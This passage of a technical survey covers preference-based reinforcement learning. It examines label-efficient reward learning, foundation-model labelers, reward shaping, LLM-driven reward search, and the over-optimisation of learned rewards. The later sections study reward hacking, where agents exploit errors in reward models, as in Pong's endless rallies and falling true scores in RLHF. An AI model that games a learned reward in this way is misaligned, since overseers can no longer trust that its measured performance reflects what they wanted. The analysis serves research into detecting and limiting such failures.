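Several successors keep PEBBLE's training loop but try to fit the reward with fewer labels. SURF is semi-supervised. When the reward model predicts the preference for an unlabelled clip pair with high confidence, SURF uses that prediction as a label. It also trains on altered copies of clips. RUNE sends the agent towards states where the reward models' predictions differ. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model.

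*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with its own, REED. The paper notes that a standard reward model is trained only on the labelled clips, which are a tiny part of the agent's experience. REED also trains part of the reward network to predict the next state from each state and action, using every step in the buffer and no labels. A single linear layer then converts what the network has learned about the environment into a reward, and only that preference-fitting stage needs the teacher.

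The table shows average scores over ten runs with an error-free simulated teacher. Each cell lists the score for the smaller label budget, then the score for the larger one. REED has two versions, and the table uses the contrastive one, which learns to pick the true next state from a set of candidates.

| Task | Label budgets | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 / 500 | 0.21 / 0.74 | 0.47 / 0.78 | 0.38 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.90 |
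| Cheetah, run | 50 / 500 | 0.35 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
| Press button | 2,500 / 10,000 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.68 | 0.35 / 0.59 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| Sweep into hole | 2,500 / 10,000 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.48 | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.21 / 0.47 |

These scores reflect both how quickly an agent learns, in environment steps, and how well it performs at the end. At each point in training, Metcalf and colleagues divide the learned-reward agent's return by the true-reward agent's, and then they average the ratios over the whole run. An agent that spends half its training at 0.3 and the other half at 1.0 scores 0.65, the same as an agent that stays at 0.65 throughout, so the score alone doesn't show final performance.

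REED helps most when labels are scarce. With 50 labels on the walker, it scores three times as high as PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED matches existing methods that have ten times as many labels, but in their table it falls slightly short. With 50 labels, REED scores 0.62 and 0.70 on the two movement tasks, compared with 0.74 and 0.86 for PEBBLE with 500. The paper's figures for the quadruped with 50 labels can't be used to test this claim because they contradict one another (65% to 85% in the discussion, 0.31 and 0.65 in the results).

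On the robot-arm tasks, the gains are smaller and SURF does about as well. Successive observations look very similar in these tasks, so predicting the next state is too easy to teach the network much. REED's other version often failed completely on these tasks because it learned to represent every state the same way.

The label count leaves out the extra computation and time that REED needs, which Metcalf and colleagues list among its limitations. They also warn that MRN might let the policy bias the reward that guides it.

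### Labels from other tasks

The largest saving in labels comes from pretraining the reward model on related tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task quickly. If ψ stands for the reward model's weights and D_i for the labels from earlier task i, each pretraining update is

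$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\nabla_\psi\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

The inner expression is one small learning step on task i, with step size α. The outer update, with step size β, changes the starting weights so that the combined loss on the earlier tasks is lower after such a step. On a new task, the program returns to these starting weights whenever labels arrive and refits the model to all of that task's labels.

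Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others, with five runs each. They gave the agent a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget. It still matched the final performance of SAC trained on the true reward in every task except button pressing, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels.

The pretraining used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks and 6,000 simulated labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. People working at the 2017 speed would need 1,500 hours to provide them. On a task where PEBBLE uses 50,000 labels, the new method saves 47,500, so it would take 32 such tasks to save more labels than the pretraining used. It would take 158 tasks if PEBBLE used 10,000 labels on each.

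Hejna and Sadigh didn't have to collect the 1.5 million labels from people, because a program computed them from the benchmark's own rewards. Their method therefore saves labeling work when someone already has reward functions for many related tasks and lacks one only for the next task. A laboratory that starts with no reward functions would have to get those labels another way. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward trained from scratch to do better if the new task is very unlike the old ones.

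In the same experiment with a running cheetah, the pretrained method needed only about 100 labels to learn to run at a new speed, and PEBBLE did worse even with 1,000. But the pretraining data came from ten agents that had each trained for 150,000 steps on the true reward for another speed. The learning curves cover 500,000 steps and don't include these 1.5 million. PEBBLE also ran without its exploration phase, which Lee and colleagues had found helpful on movement tasks, so the comparison probably overstates the pretrained method's advantage.

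### Ratings and rankings

Another way to save labels is to get more information from each one. A comparison has two main answers, so it conveys about one bit, while a rating on a four-point scale can convey two. Ratings also imply comparisons between clips. If a teacher rates 100 clips and puts 20 in each of five classes, every clip in a higher class beats every clip in a lower one, which gives 4,000 ordered pairs. A strict ranking of the 100 clips would give 4,950. The 4,000 pairs overlap heavily, so they carry much less information than 4,000 separate judgements, but the teacher gives only 100 ratings to produce them.

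R4, the rating method from 2026, ranks one clip from each class at a time. Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels, counting one rating or one comparison as one label. The teacher has to watch two clips to make a comparison, so the older preference methods used twice as much viewing time. With equal numbers of labels, R4 learned significantly faster than all four competitors on three of six tasks and reached significantly higher final returns on four.

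The equal budget still doesn't guarantee equal effort. To give a useful rating, a person has to remember what counted as "good" an hour ago, which isn't necessary when comparing clips. The simulated teacher avoids this problem because it sorts clips by their exact return. R4 also collects feedback more often early in training than later, and it selects clips differently. Kharyal and colleagues removed both features in three tasks, and R4 did about as well without them in two, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the ratings and how R4 learns from them.

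### Foundation models as teachers

A language model or a vision-language model can replace the human teacher altogether. Human hours per label then fall to zero, and the cost moves to computing. PRIMT, the system by Wang and colleagues that uses both kinds of model, shows how much work can go into one label:

1. The language model receives the two clips as lists of numbers, and the vision-language model receives selected frames from them.
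2. Each model analyses both clips, states a preference and rates its own confidence from 0 to 1. It does this several times, with the clips in varying order.
3. Each model's answers go to a majority vote. The confidence in the result is typically the average of two numbers, the confidence of the answers that agree with the majority and the share of answers that do. If four of five answers agree with an average confidence of 0.9, the combined value is 0.85.
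4. A set of weighted rules merges the two verdicts. If the models disagree, the rules favour the vision-language model when the clips look different and the language model when they differ in how smoothly the robot moves. If neither is confident, the pair counts as undecided.

With five answers from each of the two models, 1,000 labels would take 10,000 model calls. PRIMT's example behaviour and altered clips require more calls. "Zero human labels" accurately describes such a system, but it does not show whether the system is cheaper than a person who takes three or four seconds per comparison.

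Some reward models must also be trained on labels before they can provide rewards to an agent. RoboReward's 45,000 scored episodes, like the 1.5 million pretraining labels, only need to be collected once, so how much they add to the count for each task depends on how many tasks share them.

### The theoretical price of comparisons

Statistics gives an idea of how much more expensive it is to learn from comparisons than from observed rewards. Assume that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that two clips differ by Δ in total reward. The teacher prefers the better clip with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). To estimate Δ from repeated answers with a standard error of ε, one needs about

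$$n\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)}$$

labels. If the teacher could instead report the difference itself, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, then 1/ε² reports would do. The ratio of the two is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is the price of getting a choice instead of a number. For ε = 0.1 the formulas give:

| True difference Δ | Chance of preferring the better clip | Comparisons needed | Noisy reports needed |
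|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | about 950 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 15,000 | 100 |

The penalty is at least a factor of four, and it grows exponentially with the difference between the clips. When one clip is far better, nearly every answer is the same, so the answers give little information about whether it is better by 5 or by 8. The size of the difference doesn't matter if the agent only has to choose between those two clips, but it does when the agent must weigh one large reward against many small ones, as with the divers in Seaquest.

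Reward models generalize across pairs of clips instead of estimating each pair separately. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of labels needed for a given average error grows roughly in proportion to d, regardless of the number of states. It also still scales with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the labeler prefers the first clip. This factor is smallest when p is 0.5, which explains why PEBBLE selects pairs with predictions near 50:50. But people often find such pairs the hardest to judge. Hejna and Sadigh found that clips chosen because the reward models disagreed about them often looked identical to a human teacher, so they let the teacher skip pairs and counted each skip as a label.

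Learning the reward mainly increases the number of labels needed, and adds much less to the number of environment steps. Suppose that, apart from a constant offset, the learned reward is wrong by at most ε per step in every state the agent can reach. Over an episode of H steps, the error in any policy's return is then at most Hε, so the best policy under the learned reward can fall short of the truly best policy by at most 2Hε. With 1,000 steps and an error of 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 20 points, or 2% of the maximum return on the movement tasks above. Any algorithm that works with the true reward can be run on such a learned reward without a new theory of exploration.

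The bound rarely applies in practice because it depends on an assumption about every reachable state. A small average error on the labelled clips doesn't limit the error in a state that no teacher has seen.

The simulated teachers in most benchmarks break the other assumption, because they never choose the worse clip. Kharyal and colleagues proved that if the ratings contain no errors, the reward model can represent the true reward and the ranking step is exact, then the reward functions that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that put every rated clip in the right class order. No other training objective could narrow the choice further without additional assumptions. However, the theorem doesn't establish how many ratings are enough, and two reward functions that order every rated clip correctly can still reward different behaviour where nobody has rated a clip.

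## Can a learned reward give better results than the true one?

Agents trained on a learned reward sometimes score higher on the true reward than agents trained on the true reward itself. This is possible because real agents rarely reach the optimal policy, which by definition no other policy can outscore. If the best possible score is 1,000 and the agent trained on the true reward stops at 700, a learned reward that is easier to learn from might let the same algorithm reach 800.

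Whether an agent trained on a learned reward outperforms one trained on the true reward depends as much on the algorithm and the training budget as on the reward. With a better algorithm or more training, the true-reward agent might perform just as well.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra reward to guide an agent towards a goal. Suppose an agent starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor and moves one square left or right at each step. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching square 5, which ends the episode, and no other reward. If it moves at random, it has nothing to learn from until it first reaches square 5. The average number of moves this takes grows roughly with the square of the corridor's length, so it would be about 10,000 in a corridor of 101 squares.

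The obvious remedy, an extra reward for getting closer to the end, can change which policy is best. Suppose each step to the right adds a reward of 3, steps to the left add nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the end then gives a discounted return of 17.6. Walking to square 4 and stepping back and forth between squares 4 and 3 forever gives 18.5, so the best policy under the new reward never finishes.

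Experienced people make this kind of mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid game. The agent scores for every step on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Sixteen people submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it optimal to stay at the water and drink forever.

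Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, let squares 1 to 4 have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the end of the episode have potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

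| From square | Step right, true reward | Step right, shaped | Step left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.0 | −1.2 |

The agent now gets useful information at every step, but it can't profit from loitering. Stepping from square 1 to square 2 and back earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0. In general, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts again, so over an episode of T steps almost everything cancels:

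$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The final potential is zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This term is the same for every path from a given start, so shaping can't change which path is best. The straight walk through the corridor has a return of 7.29 with or without the shaping terms.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy optimal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, showed why shaping with a potential is safe. An agent trained this way makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no shaping reward but whose initial value estimates include the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and it can change the final score if the training budget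 runs out before the agent reaches the optimum.

A learned reward is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because the Bradley-Terry fit does not force the difference between the learned and the true reward to take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The learned reward might speed up learning as a potential does, or it might lead the agent to stay in some states to collect reward instead of completing the task.

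### Labels that shape the reward

On the robot tasks in Christiano et al. (2017), agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated labels slightly outscored agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, because the reward model gives positive reward to any behaviour that high reward usually follows. This is plausible because each label applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which moment earned the preference, so the model may also reward the movements that led up to it.

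They didn't test this explanation, and there is at least one other. When training on the learned reward, they added an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its actions, to make sure it explored enough while the learned reward was changing. If the true-reward agents trained without the bonus, extra exploration could account for some of the difference. The true rewards on these tasks also varied from step to step, so shaping had little to improve. A slight advantage on such tasks is weak evidence that learned rewards are better in general.

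Labels from people can add knowledge that the true reward lacks. On the four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did significantly better than the same number of simulated ones. The contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The human result comes from a single run, and it shows an advantage over simulated labels, not over training on the true reward.

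The racing game Enduro is a clearer case. Random driving earns so few points there that neither the true-reward agent, which used an algorithm called A3C, nor the agents with simulated labels learned much. But people tended to prefer clips in which the car made progress towards passing another, even if it hadn't passed yet, and the agent trained on their 5,500 labels outscored A3C. This was also a single run. A different algorithm, DQN, had already achieved a comparable score in the game, so the human labels made up for a weakness of A3C that DQN didn't share.

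In both cases the gain came from people's knowledge of what leads to success. A programmer could have used the same knowledge to write a shaped reward by hand, for example by rewarding the Enduro agent for closing the gap to the next car. To show that learning the reward helped, an experiment would also need to compare against an agent trained on that hand-written reward.

### A perfect score on one leg

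Sometimes the learned-reward agent does better in a way that the benchmark doesn't measure. When Lee and colleagues trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, on the benchmark's hand-written reward, it got the maximum score by walking on one leg. They then trained it with PEBBLE on 200 comparisons they made themselves, and it learned to walk on both legs in a more human-like way.

The benchmark score can't show this improvement, because the one-legged agent already gets full marks. If success means walking naturally, the benchmark's reward, like the learned one, is only an approximation of the true reward, in this case written by a programmer. A normalised score above or below 1 would then measure how closely the agent follows that approximation, and the two-legged agent could score lower than the one-legged agent even if people prefer it.

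The evidence for the better gait is a set of images and videos. The people who gave the labels also judged the result, and a preference for moving on two legs is easy to agree on. Confirming a less obvious improvement would take judges who didn't know which agent they were watching.

### Going beyond the demonstrations

An agent trained on a learned reward can also outperform the demonstrations used to learn it. An agent that copies demonstrations will usually do no better than the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which instead fits a reward to demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For example, if the demonstrations show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, a reward that rises with speed explains the ranking. An agent trained on that reward would get more of it by running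 at 5 metres per second than at 3.

The T-REX agents did significantly better than the demonstrations on two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, at every level of demonstration quality tested. The paper compared them with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observations learned only from the best demonstration, while generative adversarial imitation learning used all of them and was also given the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX was not given.

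The demonstrations were deliberately poor, so an agent could do much better than them without matching one trained on the true reward. The ranking also doesn't determine how the reward should behave beyond the best demonstration. A reward that rises with speed up to 3 metres per second and then stays flat fits the three demonstrations just as well, and so does a reward for leaning forward, if faster runners lean more. T-REX succeeds when the learned reward extends the trend in the demonstrations in the right direction, which the data alone can't guarantee.

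### Rewards that evolve to win

In the cases so far, designers fitted the reward to judgments of behaviour. Another approach is to adjust the reward until agents trained on it succeed at the real task. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018) applies this approach to Capture the Flag, a team game played in a 3D maze. The true reward, for winning the match, comes late and gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped.

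*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes training a population of agents in two nested loops. Each agent has its own internal reward, which can be given for events such as capturing a flag. In the inner loop, each agent learns to maximise its internal reward. In the outer loop, the program replaces weak agents with copies of stronger ones, altering the copies' internal rewards and learning settings. In tournaments, the trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

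This is strong evidence that a dense internal reward can help an agent win when the true reward is sparse. But the true reward was still available during training. It complemented the internal reward, and the outer loop used success in the game to select which internal rewards to keep. The agents also benefited from a new architecture that worked on several timescales and from practice against a varied population, so the internal reward doesn't account for all of their success.

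### Searching for reward code

Language models make a similar search possible with ordinary programs. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known system, which works in rounds:

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each one.
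3. The program scores every trained agent with the task's own measure, such as its success rate.
4. The language model sees the code of the best candidate, its score and how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes a new batch.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on every task in the Isaac suite and on 15 of 20 tasks for robot hands. Most of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the search did more than reproduce what programmers had written.

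The human-written reward in these comparisons is itself a shaped approximation. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) also trained agents directly on the measure of success. Their ten tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a bottle, use two simulated hands, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Agents rewarded only for success had an average success rate of 1.4%, compared with 79.2% for the best rewards that Eureka found and 91.8% for the researchers' own system, ARBO. ARBO's language model can look through the full record of earlier candidate rewards, including failures, before it writes the next batch.

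The pattern across tasks is consistent with reward shaping. ARBO and five other search systems reached nearly the same final performance on traffic-light control, where delays give feedback at every step. ARBO's advantage was largest on power-grid control, where feedback was sparsest.

### Counting the search

The 79.2% and 91.8% figures each come from a search that trained up to 128 agents per task and kept the best. Training one agent took about an hour on average, so a full search on one task would take roughly 128 hours if run sequentially. On the power grid, each agent trained for 10,240 environment steps, so 128 agents used 1.3 million. Reporting only the best agent's steps would understate the training used by a factor of 128.

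The search also depends on the true score, which the program uses to choose among candidate rewards. The result therefore shows that the true reward works better for choosing among candidates than as the agent's only training signal. It doesn't show that the program could have found the same reward on a task where success can't be measured.

Choosing the best of many training runs also favours lucky ones. If 128 rewards are equally good and their agents' success rates differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best will typically score about 13 points above the average. Li and colleagues trained every candidate with the same random seed, and the success rates above are the best scores seen during the search. Luck of that size can't explain a rise from 1.4% to 79.2%, but it could affect the ranking of systems that differ by a few points.

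Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, measured how much results depend on selecting the best candidate. They ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times each on each of five tasks, and every search had five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 trainings. In LEARN-Opt, the language model never sees the task's measure of success. It writes its own measures from a description of the task, and three resulting evaluation programs vote on the best candidate. They then retrained agents on each search's final reward with four random seeds that the search hadn't used.

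| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
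| Pole balancing, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |

For both systems, the average search did worse than the simulator's default, hand-written reward on all five tasks. The best of ten searches beat the default on four of five tasks for each system, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. These figures overstate how well the best rewards perform, because Cardenoso and Caarls picked each one by its score on the same four seeds that the table reports. Ten searches also require 400 training runs, and the default reward had no comparable search in this experiment.

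These searches used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, and a stronger one might do better. But when Cardenoso and Caarls tried LEARN-Opt with other models, almost all of them still averaged below the default.

Access to the true score made a large difference on some tasks. When LEARN-Opt used that score to select candidates, its average speed on Ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost level with the default. Results barely changed on the humanoid and cabinet tasks and got worse on pole balancing.

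A good score on the seed used in the search can also be hard to repeat. Agents trained with LEARN-Opt's best cabinet reward kept the drawer open on 82% of steps with that seed, but on 52% with new seeds. Someone who needs one working policy can still keep the lucky agent, provided it works when tested from new starting positions. But showing that the reward itself is better requires results on new seeds.

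For a fair comparison, the baseline needs as much search as the learned reward. If a system trains 128 agents on different rewards, the baseline should also include 128 training runs on the true reward, with different seeds, learning rates and exploration settings, or one run that is 128 times as long. A hand-written reward should go through as many rounds of revision as the learned one. Researchers should then retrain the best setup from each side with new seeds and compare only those scores.

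People usually search for a good hand-written reward too, but few papers report it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Such a reward can become overfit to the algorithm its designer used. They also tested 5,196 rewards in the hunger-and-thirst game and ranked them by the true score of the agents trained on them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agents trained on one reward had a cumulative score of at most about 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and at least 87,000 with 0.8.

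An old hand-written reward can give worse results than one newly found by search simply because it was tuned for an earlier algorithm. The newer reward may have the same problem when the algorithm changes again.

Booth and colleagues also used four learning algorithms to compare 107 rewards that their participants had tried. Every algorithm available to the participants could learn the game from the plain task score, yet 29 of the 30 participants added shaping. For two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C, the plain task score was the best of the 107 rewards.

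## Why can more training lower the true score?

A learned reward that helps an agent early in training can mislead it later. The reward model is trained on labels for behaviour the agent has already shown. Further training moves the agent towards whatever the model rates highest, which soon includes behaviour that no label covers. The model overrates some of this behaviour, and the agent learns to produce it because it is trained to maximise the ratings. From then on, more training raises the learned reward but lowers the true score, a problem called over-optimisation.

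### Endless rallies in Pong

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes played endless rallies, which is a version of this problem. The first clips came from an untrained agent that moved at random, losing many points and winning few, so they probably taught the reward model a lot about losing and little about winning. If the reward only penalises lost points, an endless rally is ideal behaviour.

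With minor exceptions, the game experiments used 5,500 labels from a simulated teacher that made no mistakes, the same number as when labels arrived throughout training. Too few labels or careless teachers therefore can't explain the failure. The two sets of labels differed in the behaviour they covered.

### A small average error is not enough

Developers often test a reward model by measuring its average error on data they kept out of training. Suppose a task has a single step with 1,000 possible actions, and the test data sample them all equally often. The model rates 999 actions correctly, including the best one, which is worth 0.9, but it gives a rating of 1 to an action worth 0. The average error is only 0.001, yet an agent that maximises the learned reward picks the worthless action every time. Its regret, the gap between the best possible true score and its own, is 0.9.

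Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They proved that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low worst-case regret. They also proved that, for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

The example shows how both can be true. The agent chooses wrongly only if the model overrates the chosen action or underrates the best one, and these errors must add up to at least the regret. Each action makes up a thousandth of the data, so the regret is at most 1,000 times the average error. An average error below 0.00001 therefore guarantees a regret below 0.01. But with 100,000 actions, an average error of 0.00001 again allows one bad action to be rated 1, and the regret can be 0.9. What counts as a "sufficiently low" error depends on how rarely the data cover the actions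 an agent might choose, and a language model can write far more answers than any dataset contains.

A common precaution is regularisation, which here means penalising the agent for moving away from its starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

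If training makes every answer that the policy now gives 100 times as likely, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

Fluri and colleagues showed that similar mismatches persist under regularisation. To see why, suppose that the other 998 actions in the example are worth 0.5 each and that the starting policy picks all 1,000 equally often. The agent maximises the learned reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. The best policy for this objective picks each action with probability proportional to exp(learned reward/0.1):

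| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bad action | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| Chance of the best action | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Learned reward | 0.501 | 0.580 |
| True score | 0.500 | 0.456 |

The true score falls despite the penalty because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves. It is the same for a move towards the bad action as for an equally large move towards the best one. A penalty ten times as strong would keep the true score at 0.500, but only because the agent would learn almost nothing.

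### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the whole curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people because human labels would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

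They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in this case with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

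The score is zero at the start by definition. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and can vary with the reward model. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Distance d at the peak | True score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 2 × peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β × peak distance | 2.72 × peak distance |

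With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve for reinforcement learning looks like this:

```
  d    KL    true score (one block = 0.05)
  0     0    0.00
  2     4    █████████████████████████████ 1.45
  4    16    ████████████████████████████████████ 1.78
  6    36    ██████████████████████████████████ 1.70
  8    64    ███████████████████████████ 1.35
 10   100    ████████████████ 0.79
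 12   144    █ 0.07
```

The peak is 1.79, at a distance of 4.5. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In that case, the formula implies that, for any coefficients, an agent trained for twice the ideal time keeps only 61% of its peak gain, and one trained for three times the ideal time ends up worse than it started.

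Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the true scores of policies trained on them fell more slowly. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the true score peaked, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

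Simple random noise in the learned reward would not make the true score fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with a learned reward 4 points above the mean then have a true reward 2 points above it on average, and answers 6 points above have a true reward 3 points above. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore blame the fall mainly on errors outside the training data. If longer answers were better in the labelled pairs, for example, the learned reward may keep rising with length after extra length has stopped helping.

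### What later studies confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. A quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

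*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. So if the reward has risen and then started to fall, choosing from more answers will not raise it again.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one for the highest true score that an agent can reach. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain over the starting policy can't exceed

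$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, then 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousand times as many labels raise the ceiling by only 38%. The formula also gives a rough stopping point. With 1,000 comparisons, moving beyond a KL divergence of 7.6 can't raise the ceiling any further, and it adds to the risk of over-optimisation.

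Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true reward and varying M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The results clearly show diminishing returns, but the two logarithmic curves fit almost equally well for that model. The number of prompts also rose from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons grew, so some of the gain may have come from more varied prompts.

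The experiment used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of the ideal KL-penalised policy. It did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels. Like the 2022 study, it left out the error that arises when people's choices don't match what they want.

### Fresh labels

Collecting new labels on the agent's latest behaviour addresses the cause directly, and it needn't take many more labels. Christiano and colleagues reduced the labelling rate during training, so that each time the total number of steps doubled, the teacher answered about half as many queries per step.

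Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect on a small language model over four rounds. In each round, a larger reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in place of people. They then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. In the first round, true scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, agents that restarted from the original policy still had positive scores at that divergence.

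The best results came from fitting each new reward model to all the labels collected so far. This takes more computation, because fitting over four rounds involves processing 10,000 labels in total (1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000), compared with 4,000 if each model uses only the newest batch. But using only the newest batch also prevented the collapse. Those reward models were fitted to no more labels than the first one, so part of the benefit must come from which behaviour the labels cover.

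New labels didn't reliably fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting, its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Even with restarts, the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

These results are much less favourable than a prediction by Gao and colleagues, who assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under these assumptions, splitting training into k rounds adds βd log k to the true score. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 10 from 0.8 to 6.3. The formula assumes that each round continues from the latest policy, which was the least successful choice in the 2025 experiments.

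### Several reward models

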